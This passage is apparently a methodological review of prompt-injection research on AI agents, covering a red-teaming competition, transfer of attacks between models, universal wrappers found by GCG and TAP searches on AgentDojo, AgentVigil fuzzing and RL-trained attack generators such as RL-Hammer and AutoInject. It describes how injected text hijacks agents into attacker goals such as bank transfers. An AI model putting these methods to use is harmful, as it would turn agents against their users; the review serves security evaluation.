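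A popular template can also collect more wins because people try it more often, even if its success rate is ordinary. Four participants wrote all the attacks in the first four clusters, one participant per cluster, so the number of scenarios partly reflects how persistently each person reused a template. Prize rules can encourage this reuse. In the earlier contest, Gray Swan gave participants credit for each new combination of model and behaviour they broke, which made it worthwhile to try a successful template on the others. One person's habits can't explain the cluster with nine contributors, but that cluster covers only three scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues also note that participants may have arrived at similar templates because they knew the same techniques.

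Most winning attacks were outside these five clusters, which together contain 117 attacks, at most 4.4% of those the researchers compared. Some of the others may still share a template, because long passages about different goals can lower the similarity of two texts below 0.8.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes some families of attacks as often able to transfer across scenarios and models. The clusters don't justify "often" for scenarios, because calculating how often a template succeeds requires knowing how often it failed. CAISI and UK AISI receive the full competition data, according to Dziemian (2026) in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, so they could look for failed uses of the simulation template and calculate its success rate in each scenario. These rates would show whether the template is reliable or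 merely popular, but they wouldn't be a test on held-out tasks, because the participant could adjust the text after each failure.

Dziemian and colleagues did include failures when they compared broader strategies. They used language models to label the attacks with 27 strategies, averaging four labels per attempt, and calculated a success rate for each strategy. The highest was 4.3%, and most were between 3% and 4%, close to the 3.2% rate for all attempts. So the choice of broad strategy made little difference on average, although the overlapping labels may hide some of the effect.

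The best strategies also depended on the kind of agent. The researchers listed the top three separately for agents with specialised tools, coding agents and computer-use agents, and only one strategy appeared on more than one list. This is some evidence that no single approach works best everywhere. But the ranking may not be very stable, because the 50 most active participants produced about 88% of the activity, so a few people's preferences could change it.

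The same selection problem arises when AI agents write the attacks. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* describes a contest between attacker and defender agents in 21 held-out scenarios. Lambda, a computing company, ran the contest with researchers at Berkeley. It grouped the 1,433 winning attacks and found that many used the same rhetorical patterns across domains. The held-out scenarios test the attacker agents better than familiar tasks would. But the patterns wouldn't explain why these attacks succeeded if the losing attacks used them just as often.

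### The same attacks against other models

Dziemian and colleagues tested transfer between models directly. They selected up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all, and ran them against the 13 original models and two others. They used a smaller set of 2,449 for four models without image support. The attacker's task stayed the same, so the test doesn't show whether the attacks work on new tasks.

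| Model on which the attacks first succeeded | Attacks | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | At least 50% when repeated | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | Above 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | Above 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

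Attacks that had beaten the most resistant models often worked on weaker ones, but attacks that had beaten weak models rarely worked on the most resistant ones. Dziemian and colleagues think that an attack has to exploit a more fundamental weakness in how models follow instructions to overcome strong safety training. A simpler possibility is that some attacks are just stronger than others, so any attack strong enough to beat the most resistant model will tend to beat the rest, whether or not it exploits a different kind of weakness.

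Differences in the scenarios may also explain part of the pattern. In the main rounds, participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios but Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13. The attacks that first worked on Opus therefore come from a narrower set of scenarios, which may be easier to attack on any model. Comparing attacks that first worked on different models within the same scenarios would show how much this matters. Participants could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another during the contest, which the researchers acknowledge may make transfer look more common than it is.

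Many attacks failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model they had originally worked on. Some of the original successes must have been partly due to chance, and a failure on a new model may be too. A fair comparison is therefore between the success rate on a new model and the rate for repeats on the original model, rather than 100%. Attacks that first succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked nearly as often on many other models as they did when repeated on Opus 4.5.

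The averages for each model include these repeats. About 67 of the 2,679 attacks (2.5%) succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5. At least 22 of those were among the 44 attacks that had already succeeded against it, since at least half of the 44 worked again. Excluding those 44, the success rate of attacks from other models is at most about 1.7%.

Hofer and colleagues cite the competition as evidence of significant barriers to transfer between open-source and frontier models. The results for Qwen, whose weights are public, are consistent with that, but whether a model's weights are public doesn't explain the whole pattern. The attacks worked 51% of the time on Amazon's Nova 1 Premier, a closed model, compared with 53% on Qwen and 30% on Kimi K2 Thinking, another open model.

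The researchers published 95 attacks that had succeeded on Qwen but on none of the closed models, which is why Dziemian considers them safe to release. They make up about a third of the Qwen attacks in the transfer test, so failure to carry over to any closed model was fairly common. But the researchers ran each attack only once per model, and an attack with a 5% chance of working on each of ten closed models would fail on all ten about 60% of the time. The researchers also chose the 95 because they failed to transfer, so using them to estimate how well human-written attacks carry over between models would give too low a figure.

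## Universal injections tested on an unseen AgentDojo suite

The CAISI red team found that attacks written for Workspace also worked in other suites, but its published figures don't show how much of their success came from familiar tasks. Hofer and colleagues measured this more directly, using automated searches to develop universal wrappers on tasks from three AgentDojo suites. They then tested the wrappers on those tasks, on new tasks in the same suites, and on the Travel suite, which the searches had not used.

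The agents ran on Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, two small open models with about four billion parameters each, and on GPT-5, a frontier model at the time. The results for Qwen and GPT-5 differ too much for an average of the two to represent either model.

### Two ways of searching for a wrapper

One search method was GCG, the gradient method that earlier studies had used on text tasks and web agents. It placed 15 random tokens before the attacker's goal and 15 after it, then tried 256 replacements at each of up to 800 steps. The universal version optimised a single set of these tokens over all the source pairs.

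The gradients may have contributed little. In a test on single task pairs from Slack and Workspace, Hofer and colleagues replaced the gradient-based suggestions with random ones and kept the rest of the search the same. The random version succeeded against Qwen about 33% of the time, compared with about 25% for the standard version.

The other search, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), produces wrappers in ordinary language and requires only the ability to query the agent. An attacker model proposes several wrappers, and the software plants each one and runs the agent. A second language model, the evaluator, scores from 1 to 10 how far the agent's first response complies with the attacker's goal. The search drops the low-scoring wrappers, the attacker model revises the others using the feedback, and the cycle repeats. For a universal wrapper, the score is an average over the source pairs,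 and the search stops early once 80% of the pairs pass a threshold.

The evaluator, GPT-5-mini, passed too many attacks. When TAP attacked Qwen on single pairs, the evaluator passed every attack that worked, but only 52% of the attacks it passed succeeded under AgentDojo's own checks. A search that relies on such an evaluator will often stop before it finds an attack that works.

### How much was new in each test pair

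Hofer and colleagues built their 80 test pairs from five user tasks and four injection tasks in each suite. They built the 18 source pairs from three user tasks and two injection tasks in each of Workspace, Banking and Slack. They ran each universal search four times and tested each resulting wrapper six times on every test pair. The overall rate for one agent model therefore comes from 1,920 runs but only four wrappers.

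The searches developed the wrappers on source pairs that include 18 of the 80 test pairs, although the paper calls the source pairs a separate dataset. Hofer (2025) lists the task numbers in *Automated Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Agents*, a master's thesis on the same experiments, and every source task is also a test task.

The other pairs follow from the task lists. In each source suite, the search had seen three of the five user tasks and two of the four injection tasks. The 20 pairs in a suite therefore divide into six where it had seen both tasks, six where it had seen only the user task, four where it had seen only the injection task, and four where it had seen neither. Over three suites, that makes 18, 18, 12 and 12 pairs, plus 20 in Travel. Hofer gives these success rates, averaged over agent models:

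| What the search had seen | Test pairs | Universal GCG | Universal TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tasks | 18 | 25.7% | 28.2% |
| Only the user task | 18 | 16.0% | 26.0% |
| Only the injection task | 12 | 16.7% | 25.3% |
| Neither task, but the suite | 12 | 8.3% | 23.8% |
| Nothing from the suite (Travel) | 20 | 10.6% | 21.4% |

Including the source pairs in the test set raised the overall averages only slightly. Over the remaining 62 pairs, TAP's average is about one point lower and GCG's is about three points lower.

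TAP loses only about four points from the source pairs to completely new pairs in the same suites, while GCG loses 17. This fits Hofer and colleagues' view that GCG overfits more, meaning its strings depend more on details of the source tasks.

These are raw drops, though, and each row contains different tasks. The 12 pairs with neither task seen involve six injection tasks, so one or two difficult goals could lower the whole row's results. GCG even did slightly better in Travel than on those pairs. The two columns also can't be compared fairly, because the GCG column averages Qwen and Gemma while the TAP column averages Qwen and GPT-5. TAP wasn't run on Gemma for technical reasons.

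### Qwen and GPT-5 in Travel

TAP's average of 21.4% in Travel comes from 42.7% on Qwen and 0% on GPT-5.

On Qwen, the universal wrappers succeeded 45.2% of the time over all 80 pairs, compared with 44.6% for TAP attacks tuned to each pair separately. An attacker who knew only the general kind of agent did as well as one who knew the exact task. Hofer and colleagues suggest that searching over several tasks at once helps avoid getting stuck on weak solutions that happen to suit one task. The lenient evaluator may also have favored the universal wrappers, because a mediocre text can pass by luck on one pair but is much less likely to pass on most of 18.

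Against Qwen, the wrappers' average success rate over the three source suites was 45.4%, less than three points above their Travel rate. The drop from the source pairs themselves must be larger, because the source suites also include many new pairs. The two models averaged 28.2% on the source pairs, so their separate rates add up to about 56%. Attacks on GPT-5 succeeded at least as often on new pairs in the source suites as on the source pairs, and averaged about 6% over those suites, so GPT-5's rate on the source pairs was at most about 6%. Qwen's was therefore roughly 50% to 56%, and its raw drop to Travel was 7 to 14 points.

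Even that is small compared with the differences between the suites. The same wrappers succeeded 67.3% of the time in Slack and 20.5% in Workspace. Their success rate in Travel, the unseen suite, was twice their rate in Workspace, one of the suites they came from. Travel also partly overlaps with those suites. For example, one of its injection tasks has the agent send an email, which is a common goal in Workspace.

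GPT-5 was much harder to attack, and the universal wrappers succeeded only 4.7% of the time overall. They worked at least as well on new pairs within the source suites as on the source pairs, but failed in all 480 Travel runs. Those runs used few wrappers and goals, so the true success rate on Travel may still be above zero. Hofer and colleagues conclude that the wrappers had overfitted to the source domains rather than to particular tasks.

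A result in the thesis casts doubt on this conclusion. The wrappers succeeded against GPT-5 13.5% of the time in Slack and 5.5% in Banking, but never in Travel, the unseen suite, or in Workspace, which had supplied a third of the source pairs. (These four rates average 4.7%, as in the paper, although the thesis gives an overall rate of 5.8%.) At least one wrapper worked at least once on 24 of the 80 pairs (30%). Those 24 must all be in Slack or Banking, where they make up 60% of the pairs, so GPT-5 was fairly easy to break at least once in those two suites.

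With no attack present, GPT-5 completed all the selected user tasks in Workspace and 80% of those in Travel, so a general inability to complete tasks doesn't explain the zeros.

Nobody developed a universal wrapper in Travel, so the closest comparison for estimating the transfer gap is the attacks tuned to single Travel pairs. The source-suite averages below weight each suite equally.

| Agent model and search | Universal, source suites | Universal, Travel | Tuned to each Travel pair |
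|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, TAP | 45.4% | 42.7% | 27.2% |
| Qwen, GCG | 26.2% | 12.5% | 15.0% |
| Gemma, GCG | 7.1% | 8.8% | 31.2% |
| GPT-5, TAP | 6.3% | 0% | 0% |

GCG's success rate on Qwen halves in the Travel suite, but attacks tuned to Travel score only 2.5 points higher than the wrappers from other suites. Most of the drop therefore isn't caused by using wrappers from other suites.

Gemma shows the opposite pattern. Its universal wrappers did slightly better in Travel than in the source suites but trailed the local attacks there by 22 points. Part of that gap comes from using one text for everything, because the universal wrappers also trailed the tuned attacks by about ten points in the source suites.

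The imported TAP wrappers beat the local attacks on Qwen, which probably means the local attacks were weak. According to the thesis, GPT-5-mini wrote them, and the paper shows that a stronger attacker model does better.

On GPT-5 the estimated gap is zero because the local attacks failed as well. The Travel result therefore doesn't show that the wrappers were tied to their source domains, since Travel may just be hard to attack. But GPT-5-mini wrote these local attacks too. Hofer and colleagues describe an attack that worked on GPT-5 in what is evidently a Workspace task, with GPT-5 as the attacker model. A stronger local attack might also succeed in Travel, and that would mean there is a real transfer gap.

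### Generic texts and texts that fit the context

Hofer and colleagues sorted the successful TAP texts into two broad kinds. Generic texts are meant to override whatever the agent is doing, for example by claiming authority, without referring to the user's task. They often worked on Qwen at the first attempt but mostly failed on GPT-5. Context-fitting texts resemble content the agent would normally find during the user's task, or present the attacker's action as a step needed to finish it. The attacks that succeeded on GPT-5 were context-fitting.

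This could explain both Travel results. An override that never mentions the user's task should work as well in travel as in banking, but text disguised as part of a bill would look out of place in a list of hotels. If so, weaker models fall for injections that carry over easily, while stronger models fall only for those tied to their original setting. Hofer and colleagues use the point about overrides to explain why TAP carried over so well on Qwen. For GPT-5, they suggest more cautiously that the wrappers may depend on the language, tools or context of the source suites.

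The Qwen results support the first half, with two reservations. Context still matters, since the same wrappers worked three times as often in Slack as in Workspace. Also, the source tasks barely shaped at least one of the wrappers. Hofer reports that the search accepted the first draft it tried, which then succeeded 56.9% of the time. The attacker model had received a description of the source tasks, but it never revised the text after a failure, so it had little chance to overfit. This wrapper's success elsewhere suggests that the attacker model could already produce a template that works widely on Qwen. It provides little evidence about whether developing a text on 18 pairs makes it general.

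The second half has weaker support. A universal wrapper for GPT-5 had to work for an office, a bank and a chat service, so it could hardly imitate a bill or a calendar entry. The paper gives two examples of texts that fit their context, but each contains details of one particular case, which suggests that they come from attacks tuned to single pairs. They show what can work on GPT-5, but not what the universal wrappers looked like.

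The thesis prints one universal wrapper for GPT-5, a generic override that failed completely. It mentions several kinds of tools from the source suites and no travel tools, so even a generic text may carry traces of where it came from. But because this wrapper never worked, it can't explain why others worked in Slack and not in Travel.

The wrappers' zero success rate in Workspace is the biggest problem for the idea that they failed in Travel because they were fitted to other domains. A third of their source pairs came from Workspace, so they should have worked there at least sometimes. They may have been fitted to Slack and Banking in particular, since a search that rewards the average score can end up optimizing only for the suites where it makes progress. The success rates alone can't rule this out.

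Another possible explanation is that GPT-5 sometimes accepted an injected instruction but asked for more details before acting, which AgentDojo counts as a failed attack. If the goals in Workspace and Travel left more details open than those in Slack, the wrappers could have carried over quite well and still scored zero. Counting the runs in which GPT-5 asked about the attacker's goal would show whether this happened.

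A better test would use equal numbers of generic and context-fitting texts, sorted by people who don't know how well each text worked. The researchers could run both kinds on several agent models, in the suites the texts were written for and in others. If the explanation is right, context-fitting texts should beat generic ones on GPT-5 in their original suites and lose most of that advantage in other suites. For example, context-fitting texts written for Travel should work in Travel and do badly in Banking. If they also failed in Travel, the cause would be something about Travel. It would help to include a model more resistant than Qwen but less resistant than GPT-5, because a large relative drop is hard to see when the starting success rate is only 5%.

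### A stronger attacker model

How well TAP works depends on the attacker model, which writes the texts. Hofer and colleagues ran the attacks with GPT-5-mini and with the stronger GPT-5, and the switch to GPT-5 made far more difference to universal wrappers than to attacks tuned to one pair.

| Agent model | Kind of attack | GPT-5-mini as attacker | GPT-5 as attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Tuned to one pair | 36.6% | 44.6% |
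| Qwen3-4B | Universal | 10.7% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 | Tuned to one pair | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5 | Universal | 0.4% | 4.7% |

They explain that a single text that works on many tasks is harder to write. The weaker attacker model finds solutions that work only on individual tasks, while the stronger one finds patterns that hold across contexts. This seems plausible, and it means a weak universal attack may reflect the attacker model's limits more than how well injections can generalise.

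The table doesn't establish poor carry-over, though, because its rates cover all 80 pairs, including the source pairs. A wrapper could have a low overall rate because it worked on the source pairs and failed elsewhere, which would be a failure to generalise, or because it worked badly everywhere. Breaking down the 10.7% by what the search had seen, as in the earlier table, would distinguish the two cases.

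Chance and refusals could also account for some of the difference. Attacker models sometimes refuse to write injections because of their safety training, and GPT-5-mini refused more often than GPT-5. In the single-pair attacks, about 23% of GPT-5-mini's final texts were empty or were refusals, even after the researchers took steps to reduce the problem. A few refusals affect the average much more across four universal searches than across hundreds of single-pair searches. The 10.7% average could have come from one wrapper that worked 43% of the time and three that never worked.

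The thesis also reports 45.2% for universal TAP on Qwen but, unlike the paper, lists GPT-5-mini as the attacker model. If the thesis is right, the paper's fourfold improvement on Qwen disappears. The paper is the later account and may correct a mistake, so its version deserves more weight. In both accounts, GPT-5 wrote the universal wrappers for attacking GPT-5. The improvement there is from 0.4% to 4.7%, which is large as a ratio but starts near zero.

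### GCG strings on other agent models

Hofer and colleagues also tested GCG strings from Qwen3-4B, unchanged, on seven other models. They used 20 task pairs and kept only the searches whose strings had worked on Qwen3-4B at least once.

On Qwen3-32B, a larger model from the same family, the universal strings succeeded 36.0% of the time, compared with 47.5% on the original model. The success rate of strings tuned to one pair fell further, from 61.3% to 24.7%. Strings that have to work on many tasks may depend less on the quirks of one model. The larger drop for the tuned strings could also arise because choosing strings that had already worked inflates the original rate, probably more for the tuned strings.

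The attacks rarely worked on models outside the family. Both kinds of string succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the universal strings reached 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. As in the earlier web-agent tests, the strings transferred far better to a new task than to an unrelated model.

### AgentVigil and its split

Hofer's comparison of GCG and TAP leaves out *AgentVigil*, an automated search that Wang, Siu and colleagues (2025) had reported to succeed on unseen AgentDojo tasks a year earlier. It adapts fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it many altered inputs to see which ones cause problems. The program starts with handwritten injection templates, has a small language model rewrite them, and tries the new versions on the agent. Versions that succeed often, or succeed on tasks where earlier ones failed, are more likely to be rewritten again.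 Like TAP, the program doesn't need the agent model's weights.

Wang and colleagues describe their AgentDojo split as a random division of the task pairs in each suite, with 142 pairs for the search and 173 for the test. Splitting by pairs could put the same tasks on both sides, but the numbers point to a stricter division. Suppose that they divided the user tasks and the injection tasks of each suite in half, rounding down for the search, and only paired tasks from the same side:

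| Suite | Search pairs | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 20 × 3 = 60 | 20 × 3 = 60 |
| Slack | 10 × 2 = 20 | 11 × 3 = 33 |
| Travel | 10 × 3 = 30 | 10 × 4 = 40 |
| Banking | 8 × 4 = 32 | 8 × 5 = 40 |
| Total | 142 | 173 |

The totals match exactly. This split would also explain why the two sets contain only 315 of the benchmark's original 629 pairs, since it leaves out every pair with one task from each side. If the pairs were split this way, both tasks were new in every test pair, and the result is comparable to the row for neither task seen in Hofer's experiment. Every suite still appeared on both sides, so the test doesn't cover a new domain.

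They ran the search against an agent using o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and kept the five highest-scoring templates. They repeated the experiment with GPT-4o on VWA-adv, a benchmark of attacks on web agents that work with text and images. They used 99 tasks for the search and 100 for the test.

| Benchmark and agent model | Attack | Search tasks | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, o3-mini | AgentVigil | 71% | 65% |
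| AgentDojo, o3-mini | Handcrafted baseline | 38% | 34% |
| VWA-adv, GPT-4o | AgentVigil | 60% | 59% |
| VWA-adv, GPT-4o | Handcrafted baseline | 36% | 44% |

Nobody had tuned the handcrafted attacks to the search tasks, but on AgentDojo they also did four points worse on the test tasks, so the test half was probably a little harder. AgentVigil's lead over them barely changed, from 33 points to 31, which is good evidence that its templates carried over to new tasks in familiar suites.

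On VWA-adv, AgentVigil's success rate fell only from 60% to 59% on the test tasks, but the handcrafted attacks did eight points better there, so AgentVigil's lead shrank from 24 points to 15. The test tasks may have been easier, which would hide some loss in how well its templates work on new tasks. With about 100 tasks in each set, the change in the lead could also be due to chance.

The 65% isn't comparable with Hofer's 45.2%. The agent models differ, and Wang and colleagues counted a success if any of the five templates worked, so the 65% is closer to ASR@5. If each template worked on 19% of the pairs, independently of the others, the five together would succeed on 65%. Their average success rate would have to be above 19% to reach that total if they tended to work on the same pairs.

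The templates carried over less reliably to other agent models. On the AgentDojo test pairs, they succeeded more often than the handcrafted attacks on GPT-4o-mini (43% vs. 28%), but less often on GPT-4o (19% vs. 25%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (4% vs. 8%). Claude was also more vulnerable to the handcrafted attacks on VWA-adv, and after inspecting those results, Wang and colleagues suspected that simpler texts work better on Claude. If so, a search that makes templates more elaborate to beat one model could make them less effective against another, even on the same tasks.

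## Learned suffixes and a trained attacker carried beyond banking tasks

AgentVigil keeps the templates that work and has a fixed language model rewrite them. RL-Hammer and AutoInject instead train the model that writes the attacks. Chen and colleagues, who developed AutoInject, compared it with RL-Hammer by testing attacks from AgentDojo's Banking suite on new user tasks and then on other suites.

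### How an attack generator learns

Both methods use reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error. The model generates several texts for a single attacker goal, and the software runs the agent on each one. Each text gets a score, for instance 1 if the agent carries out the goal and 0 if it doesn't. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make it more likely to write texts like the successful ones and less likely to write texts like the failures.

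The version used here, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each text with the others in its group. If the $G$ texts in a group have scores $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the adjustment for text $i$ depends on

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

If one text in a group of eight succeeds, it gets a value of about 2.5 and each failure gets about −0.4. If all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. This usually happens at the start of training against a resistant agent. RL-Hammer avoids this problem by training against an easily attacked agent model and a resistant one together. AutoInject adds a second language model, which judges whether a new text looks more promising than the best one so far.

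RL-Hammer trains an eight-billion-parameter model to turn the attacker's goal into a complete injection, while AutoInject trains a smaller model to write a suffix of up to 30 tokens, which follows one of AgentDojo's stock wrappers. AutoInject's main experiments tune the suffix to each task pair through repeated queries. Only the transfer experiments reuse a finished suffix.

### RL-Hammer's own held-out tests

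Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, tested RL-Hammer mostly on InjecAgent, an older and simpler benchmark in which the agent has only the tool it needs for the user's task and the tool the attacker wants it to use. They used 310 cases for training, 100 for validation and 100 for testing.

| Agent model | Best attack without training | RL-Hammer trained on this model | Best RL-Hammer trained only on other models |
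|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3% | 98% | 63% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 72% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5% | 92% | 56% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 83% | 36% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0% | 77% | 38% |

These rates are very high for resistant models, although the paper's claim of at least 80% on every model doesn't match its own figures for GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet. As in the earlier experiments, success fell sharply when the agent model changed, and it almost disappeared on GPT-5.

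It is less clear how new the test cases were. The three sets total 510 cases, the same number as in the part of InjecAgent where the attacker wants a harmful action, which combines 17 user tasks with 30 attacker goals. If Wen and colleagues split that part at random, practically every goal in the test set also appeared in training with a different user task. RL-Hammer's model receives only the goal, so it would have been rewriting goals it had already been trained on.

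On AgentDojo, where the agent has all the tools in its environment, the researchers again used 100 cases for testing and 100 for validation, and trained on the rest. RL-Hammer succeeded in 51% of cases on GPT-4o and 26% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 21% and 12% for the best stock attack they tried. The agents completed only 63% and 40% of the attacker's goals even when given them as ordinary user requests, so many of the failed attacks may have had goals the agents couldn't complete anyway. The researchers didn't hold out a suite from training, so the AgentDojo result, too, tests transfer to new cases in familiar environments.

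RL-Hammer tends to settle on a single pattern and use it for every goal. A language model judged that about 96% of pairs of its injections used the same strategy. Separate training runs sometimes settled on different patterns. Wen and colleagues tried rewarding variety, but the attacker learned to satisfy the measure with superficial changes, such as different capitalisation or an irrelevant question at the start, without changing the underlying attack.

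They suggest that an attacker could discard the trained model and reuse the wrapper, meaning the words the model puts around the goal. If that works, mostly the wrapper carries over, and a trained attacker differs less from a universal injection than it seems to. But they didn't report a separate test of a fixed wrapper taken from the model, so it is unclear how much rewriting each goal contributes. Later attacker models, such as the one in *PISmith* (2026), also use reinforcement learning.

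### AutoInject with access to the test tasks

AutoInject does well against most agent models when it can tune a suffix to each task pair. On the full AgentDojo benchmark, it succeeded on 58.0% of pairs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 23.6% for the best stock wrapper. With GPT-5-nano, a small and fairly resistant model, it succeeded on 11.5% of pairs, while no stock attack exceeded 2%.

AutoInject's advantage over other automated searches is less certain. On the 80 pairs that Hofer and colleagues used, it succeeded against Qwen3-4B 42.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues compare this with 36.6% for TAP, a tree search, when GPT-5-mini wrote its attacks, but TAP reached 44.6% with GPT-5. AutoInject's result is impressive for a generator with 1.5 billion parameters, but it doesn't establish that reinforcement learning finds stronger attacks than a tree search with a capable attacker model.

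These results are a rough guide to how well a locally developed attack does in each setting. They don't measure transfer, because AutoInject could query the agent on every test pair.

### Two tests with unequal conditions

The fixed-injection test runs the attack on all 16 Banking user tasks with the same attacker goal. This is the smallest shift, since the user task is new but the suite is familiar. The cross-task test uses eight pairs, two from each of the four suites, so six are outside Banking and have different goals, tools and data.

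| | AutoInject | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| What carries over | A finished suffix | A trained attacker model |
| Text on a new task | Same suffix | Newly written |
| Source tasks | 5 pairs, chosen for high success | 114 tasks |
| Queries during development | At most 260 | 3,900 |

RL-Hammer had far more source tasks and 15 times as many queries in this comparison, but far less training than in its original experiments. Its 3,900 queries over 114 tasks come to only about 34 per task. The original training made 40 passes through the goals and generated eight texts per goal on each pass, for a total of 320 per goal and about 99,000 altogether. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026), a defence paper that uses RL-Hammer as a test attack, includes an example in which the attack beats an undefended Llama model after 20 such passes. At eight texts per task, 3,900 queries would allow only about four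 passes.

RL-Hammer may therefore have done worse in the comparison because it had too little training, not because trained attackers generalise badly. AutoInject also started from pairs on which attacks were already known to work well, which could favour its suffixes. The experiment is better evidence of which method needs less training than of whether a fixed suffix or a trained model carries over better. To test which carries over better, an experiment would need to give both methods the same source pairs and train each until it stops improving.

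### RL-Hammer on GPT-5-nano

RL-Hammer's 25.0% success rate on the eight cross-task pairs against GPT-5-nano came entirely from Banking. The attack succeeded on both Banking pairs and failed on all six pairs from Workspace, Slack and Travel.

If two successes were spread at random among eight pairs, both would land on the Banking pairs one time in 28. The pattern probably isn't just luck, but it comes from only one of five agent models, and a striking pattern is more likely to appear by chance when there are several results to check.

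The six failures don't show that RL-Hammer's skill is specific to Banking either. AutoInject, which was tuned to each pair, succeeded against GPT-5-nano on 36.6% of the Banking pairs but only 11.5% of the whole benchmark, which implies a rate of about 7% outside Banking. At that rate, even an attack tuned to each of the six pairs would fail on all of them about 65% of the time.

The raw drop from Banking to the other suites is therefore as large as it could be, while the transfer gap might be close to zero. Measuring the gap would require a larger set of test pairs on which local attacks sometimes work. GPT-5-nano may be a poor choice because attacks on it so rarely succeed outside Banking that a transferred attack has little room to do worse.

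### AutoInject on Gemini 2.5 Flash

AutoInject showed the opposite pattern on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its suffixes succeeded 1.7% of the time in the fixed-injection test, where just the user task changed, but 55.8% of the time in the cross-task test. If distance from the source tasks were the main influence, the fixed-injection rate should have been the higher of the two.

The fixed-injection test uses only one attacker goal. If Gemini rarely completes that goal, even a general suffix will fail with nearly every user task. The cross-task test averages over several goals, some of which may be much easier. The choice of injection task can therefore affect the results more than the difference between the source and test tasks does.

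The Banking suite as a whole doesn't seem to be the obstacle, since a random search tuned to each pair, which Chen and colleagues used as a baseline, succeeded on 56.9% of the 144 Banking pairs with Gemini. The two main remaining explanations are that this particular goal may be hard, or that the transferred suffixes may do badly on it even though an attack developed on the test tasks would work. Developing a suffix for it on those tasks would distinguish the two. Giving Gemini the goal as an ordinary user request would also show whether the model can complete it at all.

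An earlier version of the paper lists eight cross-task pairs, and the two from Banking use the same injection task as that version's fixed-injection test. If the comparison with RL-Hammer kept this arrangement, and the two Banking pairs also succeeded about 1.7% of the time, the six pairs from other suites would have averaged about 74%. That would be a very strong result for text developed in Banking, and the overall rate of 55.8% would understate it.

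It would still be unclear how much of the success came from the learned suffix. The suffix follows a stock wrapper, which by itself succeeded on 23.6% of all AgentDojo pairs with Gemini. The wrapper's success rate on these eight pairs could be much higher or lower, depending on the goals. Running the wrapper alone on the same pairs would show how much the suffix adds.

### The user's task usually fails

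In the cross-task test on Gemini, the agent achieved the attacker's goal more than half the time but completed the user's task (utility) only 6.7% of the time. If both figures describe the same runs, the agent achieved the attacker's goal and left the user's task undone in at least 49% of them.

An attack like this can still do serious damage, since the agent can send a bank transfer even if it fails to summarise a bill. But a user who gets no summary has a reason to check what the agent did. An attacker who wants the agent to keep working normally, perhaps so that the attack can continue, would count many of these successful attacks as failures.

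Gemini's utility was higher, at 41.8%, when AutoInject developed suffixes for each pair on the full benchmark. Part of the difference may come from the choice of pairs, but transfer could also plausibly reduce utility. During development, AutoInject can reward suffixes that also let the agent finish the user's task. Chen and colleagues point out that an attacker can use transferred suffixes without information about the user's task at the time of the attack. This is convenient for the attacker, but it also means that the suffixes aren't adjusted to avoid disrupting that task.

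How well an attack achieves the attacker's goal and how well it preserves the user's task can thus carry over to different degrees. ASR alone does not distinguish a suffix that makes the agent abandon the user's task from one that lets the agent complete it, so that the hijacking goes unnoticed.

### How much eight pairs can establish

The paper reports statistically significant results on four of the five agent models in the comparison with RL-Hammer, but its table appears to mark only three as significant. This may be an error in the text or in the marking. Three is the safer number, though even for those models, significance depends on what the test treated as an independent observation.

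For their main results, the researchers use McNemar's test, which counts only cases where one attack succeeds and the other fails. With one outcome for each of eight pairs, an attack would have to win on at least six pairs and lose on none to reach the usual 5% threshold. But eight outcomes can only produce rates that are multiples of 12.5%, and 55.8% is not one, so the researchers must have run each pair several times, perhaps with different suffixes.

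Repeated runs mostly measure how reliably the attacks work on the same eight pairs. They can't show whether the result would hold for other pairs, as a claim about new tasks requires, so treating all those runs as independent would make significance much easier to reach without adding that evidence. With only two pairs per suite, one unusually easy goal can change a suite's result by 50 points.

### One source task or several

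The earlier version of the paper also tested whether suffixes carry over between agent models. For each of six models, the researchers took a suffix that had worked on one particular Banking pair. They then ran it on all six models in the same two kinds of test.

GPT-4o-mini was vulnerable to suffixes from every source model, with success rates of 37.5% to 62.5%. GPT-5 resisted nearly every attack. Even its own suffix failed on all eight cross-task pairs and worked on only one of the 16 Banking user tasks. Those 16 include the source task, where the suffix had already succeeded, so the one success may not be on a new task.

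Suffixes developed on GPT-5 succeeded on four of the eight cross-task pairs with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini. With so few pairs, the stock wrapper could do as well by chance without a learned suffix. If it has a 24% chance of success on each pair, it will succeed on at least four of eight about one time in ten.

The web-agent experiments had left open whether a string carries over better when it comes from more source cases. To test this, the researchers developed suffixes on several Banking user tasks at once, with the same attacker's goal, and tried them on all 16. (The paper gives the number of source tasks as four in one place and five in another.) Success rose for only some combinations of source and test model, reaching 68.8% for suffixes developed on Gemini 2.0 Flash and tested on GPT-4o-mini. On the models they were developed for, the suffixes succeeded only 6.2% to 50% of the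 time.

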